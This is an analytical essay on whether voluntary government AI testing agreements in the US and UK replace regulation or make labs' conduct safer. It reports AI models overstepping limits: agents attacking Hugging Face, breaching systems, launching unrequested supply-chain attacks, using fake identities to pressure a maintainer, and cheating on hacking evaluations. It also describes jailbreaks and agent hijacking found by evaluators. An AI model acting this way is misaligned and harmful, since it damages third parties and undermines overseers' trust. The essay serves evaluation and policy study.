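The US administration that expanded voluntary testing also opposed binding rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

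The White House also intervened in Utah, where a Republican legislator's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Less than three months later, the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

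It is doubtful that the agreements themselves replaced regulation in these cases, although the events fit that pattern. The White House could have opposed the Utah bill without them, and the Biden administration, which had a different view of regulation, signed the first two. A preference for voluntary methods explains both the new agreements and the opposition to state laws. A shared cause can therefore encourage agreements and hinder laws, as this preference did, or encourage both, as public alarm might. It will be hard to distinguish the first case from replacement by comparing countries.

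xAI's behaviour fits replacement better. The company sued Colorado over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker act in its place (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). That same month, xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models. It accepted voluntary oversight while resisting a binding law, but the testing and the law covered different subjects, and there is no evidence that xAI agreed to the testing to avoid the law.

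The federal agreements did not stop states from regulating AI. California's law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, came a year after the first two agreements. According to *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), states took over as the country's main AI regulators in 2025.

Congress may turn some voluntary work into law. A House draft of June 2026 would have codified existing federal programmes and blocked state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced in July, it would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published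 an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force.

Her revised version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, but Trump can still veto bills. If Congress passes a frontier law in 2027, the election would explain it at least as well as CAISI's agreements, which will have existed for more than two years by then.

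### One chance in seventy

A statistical test on the table of jurisdictions gives an impressive but worthless result. Such a test could compare four jurisdictions that have safety agreements but no frontier law (the US federal government, the UK, Australia and Singapore) with four that have a frontier law but no known agreements (the EU, California, New York and Illinois).

| | Frontier law | No frontier law |
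|---|---|---|
| Safety agreement | 0 | 4 |
| No safety agreement | 4 | 0 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would produce a split at least this lopsided. If four of the eight jurisdictions were chosen at random to have a law, there would be 70 possible choices, and only one would give every law to a jurisdiction without an agreement. The one-sided probability is therefore 1 in 70, or about 0.014. Researchers often treat probabilities below 0.05 as statistically significant, so this looks like good evidence that agreements are associated with an absence of law.

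But the laws were not distributed at random among the eight. The researcher chose the first four because they had agreements and no laws, and the second four because they had laws and no agreements. This choice guarantees the pattern even if agreements have no effect.

The missing jurisdictions change the result:

| Added to the original eight | One-sided probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.014 |
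| Japan (agreement, no frontier law) | 0.008 |
| South Korea (both) | 0.040 |
| Four countries with neither | 0.14 |
| South Korea and four countries with neither | 0.32 |
| 100 countries with neither | 0.86 |

Countries with neither an agreement nor a law matter so much because they show that having no agreement does not usually go with having a law. Most of the world is probably in this group. Rwanda is too, since its memorandum is about adoption. Adding *n* such countries changes the probability to C(4+*n*, 4) / C(8+*n*, 4), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four extra countries this is 70/495, or about 0.14.

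The original cells are also weak evidence. New York's law has not taken effect. More seriously, three of the four laws come from US states, while the US federal government has agreements with five labs. A state has no national testing institute to sign for it, so its lack of an agreement is weak evidence of its attitude to safety. Counting the United States once, as a country with both agreements and frontier laws, reduces the original eight jurisdictions to five and raises the probability to 0.4.

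A high probability would not prove that agreements have no effect, because a test with so few laws could easily miss an effect. In a fairer study, researchers would choose the countries before looking at the outcome. They could start with the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, formed in November 2024, and record which signed agreements and which later legislated. With about ten members, the sample would still be too small to settle much, so researchers would have to rely mostly on the history of individual decisions.

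### Mythos and the evidence worth looking for

The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is a promising place to look for learning because evaluators can measure hacking skill. Within a few months, the model's abilities helped prompt talk in Washington of mandatory reviews, an executive order on voluntary ones, and Singapore's agreement with Microsoft. The same model thus contributed to both a memorandum and a push for regulation, as the shared-cause explanation predicts.

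It is harder to find a case where a government's own tests changed the decision. CAISI's findings reportedly had little influence even when the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline. Officials could have been just as alarmed by what Anthropic and outside security experts told them.

To show that an agreement influenced regulation, a researcher would need a finding that evaluators could have obtained only through privileged access, and written evidence that officials relied on it. A bill's impact assessment or a briefing to a minister might contain both. The finding would also have to reach officials before it became public.

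The British institute's letter to Burnham cites evidence that labs' use of AI to build new models is speeding up development, and it is worth checking where that evidence came from. A year earlier, in its memorandum with DSIT, Google DeepMind had agreed to share signs of accelerating AI progress. If some of the letter's evidence was shared under that agreement, the memorandum helped to change a prime minister's mind. But Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he addressed MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and he could have heard much the same from them directly.

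Because the institute temporarily lost access to American models, someone who can read its advice could also compare what it told ministers about the models it tested before release and the ones it saw only later. If the advice was equally early and specific for both, the agreements added little to what ministers knew.

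## Whether memoranda predict safer conduct by the labs

Government testing has led labs to fix specific weaknesses in their products. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the American and British institutes in 2025. There is no clear public case of a lab delaying or cancelling a release because of what a government evaluator found under an agreement. Nearly every leading lab has signed one, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether labs that sign behave more safely than labs that don't.

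An agreement can make a model safer only if the lab gives evaluators access, the evaluators test the model and find a problem, and the lab corrects it. If the problem is serious enough, the lab must also change when it releases the model, or to whom.

| Step | Best public example | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI gave UK AISI model versions with some guardrails removed | Whether labs hand over every major model |
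| Evaluation | UK AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated network attack | What CAISI has tested since it stopped publishing |
| Finding | CAISI found a way to take over a ChatGPT Agent session | Which weaknesses the evaluators missed |
| Correction | OpenAI fixed that weakness within one business day | Whether similar weaknesses came back in later products |
| Release decision | None clearly documented | What the lab had planned before it saw the results |

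### What the institutes found in 2025

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

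That was a fast response to a serious problem. But CAISI appears to have found the problem after the release, so the fix protected existing customers and did not affect the launch.

UK AISI worked on a different danger, the use of OpenAI's models to help make biological weapons. From May 2025, its team looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards for any harmful request. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. Evaluators attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the evaluators tried again. This continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

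UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by retraining some of its classifiers (programs that detect harmful content) and correcting product settings that had let such content pass unchecked. OpenAI says UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The evaluators could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

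Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that guard models such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists ways in which government testers disguised harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. The company patched some of these weaknesses individually. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking that attack alone would have left similar ones open. The restructuring is probably the most important correction in either account because of its breadth.

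Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in looking cooperative. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements but refers readers to the companies for details. The accounts are still fairly credible because they describe specific failures, and OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers.

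It is less clear how much the signed documents contributed. Anthropic writes that the institutes tested its classifiers as part of its agreements with them. But UK AISI began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards two months before OpenAI signed its memorandum with DSIT.

The American AI safety institute's first two memoranda, from August 2024, are better evidence that such agreements predict safer conduct. Within four months, they had led to joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the British and American institutes published.

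### Tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's 2026 publications give much more detail about what models can do than about what labs did in response. In April it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed US officials.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

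The harder kind was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

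A newer version did better a month later, finishing the company simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at the company simulation, the chance of seeing an improvement at least this large would be about 0.18 by Fisher's exact test. The newer version's success on the industrial simulation is better evidence of progress.

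The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. In July the institute also reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes high scores harder to interpret.

In a test published on 28 September, UK AISI examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would launch a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. In such an attack, someone slips malicious code into software that other people then install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version launched such attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Every run was a simulation, and the evaluators had switched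 off OpenAI's classifiers against hacking.

OpenAI's own tests had been more favourable to Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, since a model may behave well in everyday programming and badly when it is struggling to solve a hacking challenge. That makes the British test more valuable, because a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was safer overall.

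OpenAI evidently knew about results of this kind when it began releasing Astra on 3 September. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the launch announcement omitted these results, but OpenAI's longer safety document described outside evaluations in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. OpenAI may have changed something in response, but it has not publicly identified any change.

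### What did change releases in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative, giving access only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software when it announced the model in April. It later said that models of this class "present significant risks" and that it hoped to release their abilities more widely once it had strong enough safeguards. UK AISI published its evaluation after the announcement, addressed its advice to organisations that might be attacked, and reported no change to the release.

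OpenAI also relied mainly on its own investigation when it decided what protection GPT-6 Astra needed. It found that the model could build a working attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, which called for stronger safeguards against criminals using the model and unauthorised actions by the model.

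The state was much more involved in the case of Anthropic's Fable 5. In June, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

Researchers at Amazon found the weakness behind the order. Tom's Hardware reports that they had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a widely used product, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's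 position.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree as well. According to DW, Lutnick noted in the letter lifting the restrictions that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them.

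This is the closest public example of government testing affecting a release. The export controls took the models off the market, and CAISI's review helped bring them back. An existing relationship with the company presumably made the review faster. But no memorandum gave anyone the power to stop the release, and the finding that prompted the controls came from another company.

Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards even though its parent department had considered them too weak to leave in place. Perhaps they were strong overall but had one important gap, or perhaps the department had other reasons for acting. CAISI has not published an assessment that would explain the difference.

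The labs changed their training mainly because of incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments and a halt to external tests of hacking ability. Neither company has attributed its pause to a finding by CAISI or UK AISI.

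### How companies kept their 2023 pledges

Only one large study has checked whether AI companies do what they promise governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies began making to the Biden White House in July 2023. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

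The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 and Apple last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need in order to copy a trained model.

The study gives two averages for this weakest area, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. The higher figure must be a mistake, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 20.8 per cent.

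These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero. Some high scores also reflect no action, because companies that make no image or audio models received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound.

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places and were the only companies with American testing agreements at the time. The link is partly circular, because one indicator was whether a company shares non-public information with the government, and both earned that point through their memoranda. Without that indicator, OpenAI still leads with 24 points out of 29, and Anthropic ties at 23 with Google, whose DeepMind lab had no American agreement until May 2026.

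In the same study, companies that signed the pledges in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same may be true of labs that sign memoranda, since a lab with a large safety team has more work to show government testers and less reason to fear their findings.

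Testing agreements are as voluntary as these pledges, but an agency that signs one expects a particular company's model and will notice if it doesn't arrive. The White House asked companies with very different businesses to make the same promises, and it created no mechanism to monitor compliance. Labs may therefore honour access promises at a higher rate than the 53 per cent average. That average is a better guide to what might happen under the White House accord of September 2026, which is also a joint pledge.

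### Incidents at labs that had signed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have testing agreements, disclosed or confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests, as did Meta. OpenAI's case was the attack on Hugging Face, in which nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Another OpenAI agent was responsible for the Medicare breach in Australia.

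It is unclear what would have happened without the agreements, so these incidents don't show that the agreements failed. Meta is the obvious lab to compare with the others. In June, The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* described it as the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models with the government. Meta said it hoped to sign soon and may have done so, though it does not appear to have announced an agreement. Even if it hasn't signed, one company is too few for a useful comparison.

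Counting incidents would also reward labs that don't look for them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing its agents' past activity, and a company that skipped such a review would have fewer recorded incidents. Close contact with an institute might even increase reported incidents by making a lab more willing to look for and admit them.

As with the Medicare breach, testing agreements are poorly suited to this kind of failure, which depends on how labs run their own experiments, including which systems an agent can reach and who is watching it. Government bodies show some signs of starting to examine these practices too. In July 2026, UK AISI described how it attacks the internal monitors that labs use to catch misbehaving models.

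In October NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for labs that train and test agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, labs should give agents as little access as possible, monitor them in real time, and restart an experiment only after checking that containment works. They should also consider reporting incidents and near misses to the American center. If labs adopt these practices, government bodies will learn more about the operations in which the 2026 incidents happened, but the practices create no new reporting requirements.

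UK AISI's own tests led to a similar incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and found that agents solving a hacking challenge had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

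Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, judging by the report's figures. Sol misbehaved in one of its 35, or about 3 per cent. Most of the 17 actions came from a single long episode, so comparing runs is fairer than comparing actions.

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear that the task had no permitted solution. It has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. A testing agreement therefore reduces some risks but adds another, because it puts powerful models with weakened safeguards on another organisation's computers. The risk is probably worth taking, but an agreement should also cover the evaluator's own security.

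### A comparison that could detect an effect

Because labs signed memoranda at different times, researchers could compare labs that had signed with labs that had not. They would choose one measure of safety, such as the hours a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak, and record it for both groups before and after the first group signed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, the figure rises from 10 hours to 30 at the labs that signed and from 10 to 22 at the others. The first group gained 20 hours and the second 12, so the estimated effect of signing is 8 hours. This method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the agreements. It also requires labs with no government testing of any kind, which rules out Google DeepMind before May 2026 because UK AISI had tested its models since 2023. A lab preparing to sign may also improve its safeguards beforehand, which would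 make signing look less useful than it was.

Including developers of open-weight models would enlarge the comparison group but would do little to isolate the effect of memoranda. UK AISI can test these models without an agreement because anyone can download them, and it has already tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Users can also strip the safeguards from such models. A difference between them and Claude would therefore reflect how each company releases its models more than any memorandum.

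A better experiment would take place inside a single lab. The lab and an institute could list 12 areas its safeguards must cover, such as different languages, products and types of risk. They would pick six at random for intensive government testing over the next six months and leave the other six until later. A separate team that didn't know which areas the institute had tested would then spend the same number of hours attacking each of the 12.

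If testing had no effect, the probability that all six tested areas would be stronger than all six untested ones would be 1 in 924, because there are 924 ways to choose six areas from 12. Such a result would be meaningful evidence, unlike the 1 in 70 for countries with and without frontier laws, because the tested areas would have been chosen at random. Fixes in one area might strengthen others, so the experiment could underestimate the benefit. The institute would have to report any serious flaw at once, wherever it found it.

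This experiment would show whether government testing strengthens safeguards, but not whether it changes releases. To test that, a lab would have to record its planned launch date, who would get access, and which safeguards would be in place before the evaluators reported. The institute could compare the plan with the actual release and publish the differences a year later, leaving out anything dangerous. With such a record for GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI could say whether OpenAI changed its release plans after seeing the supply-chain results.
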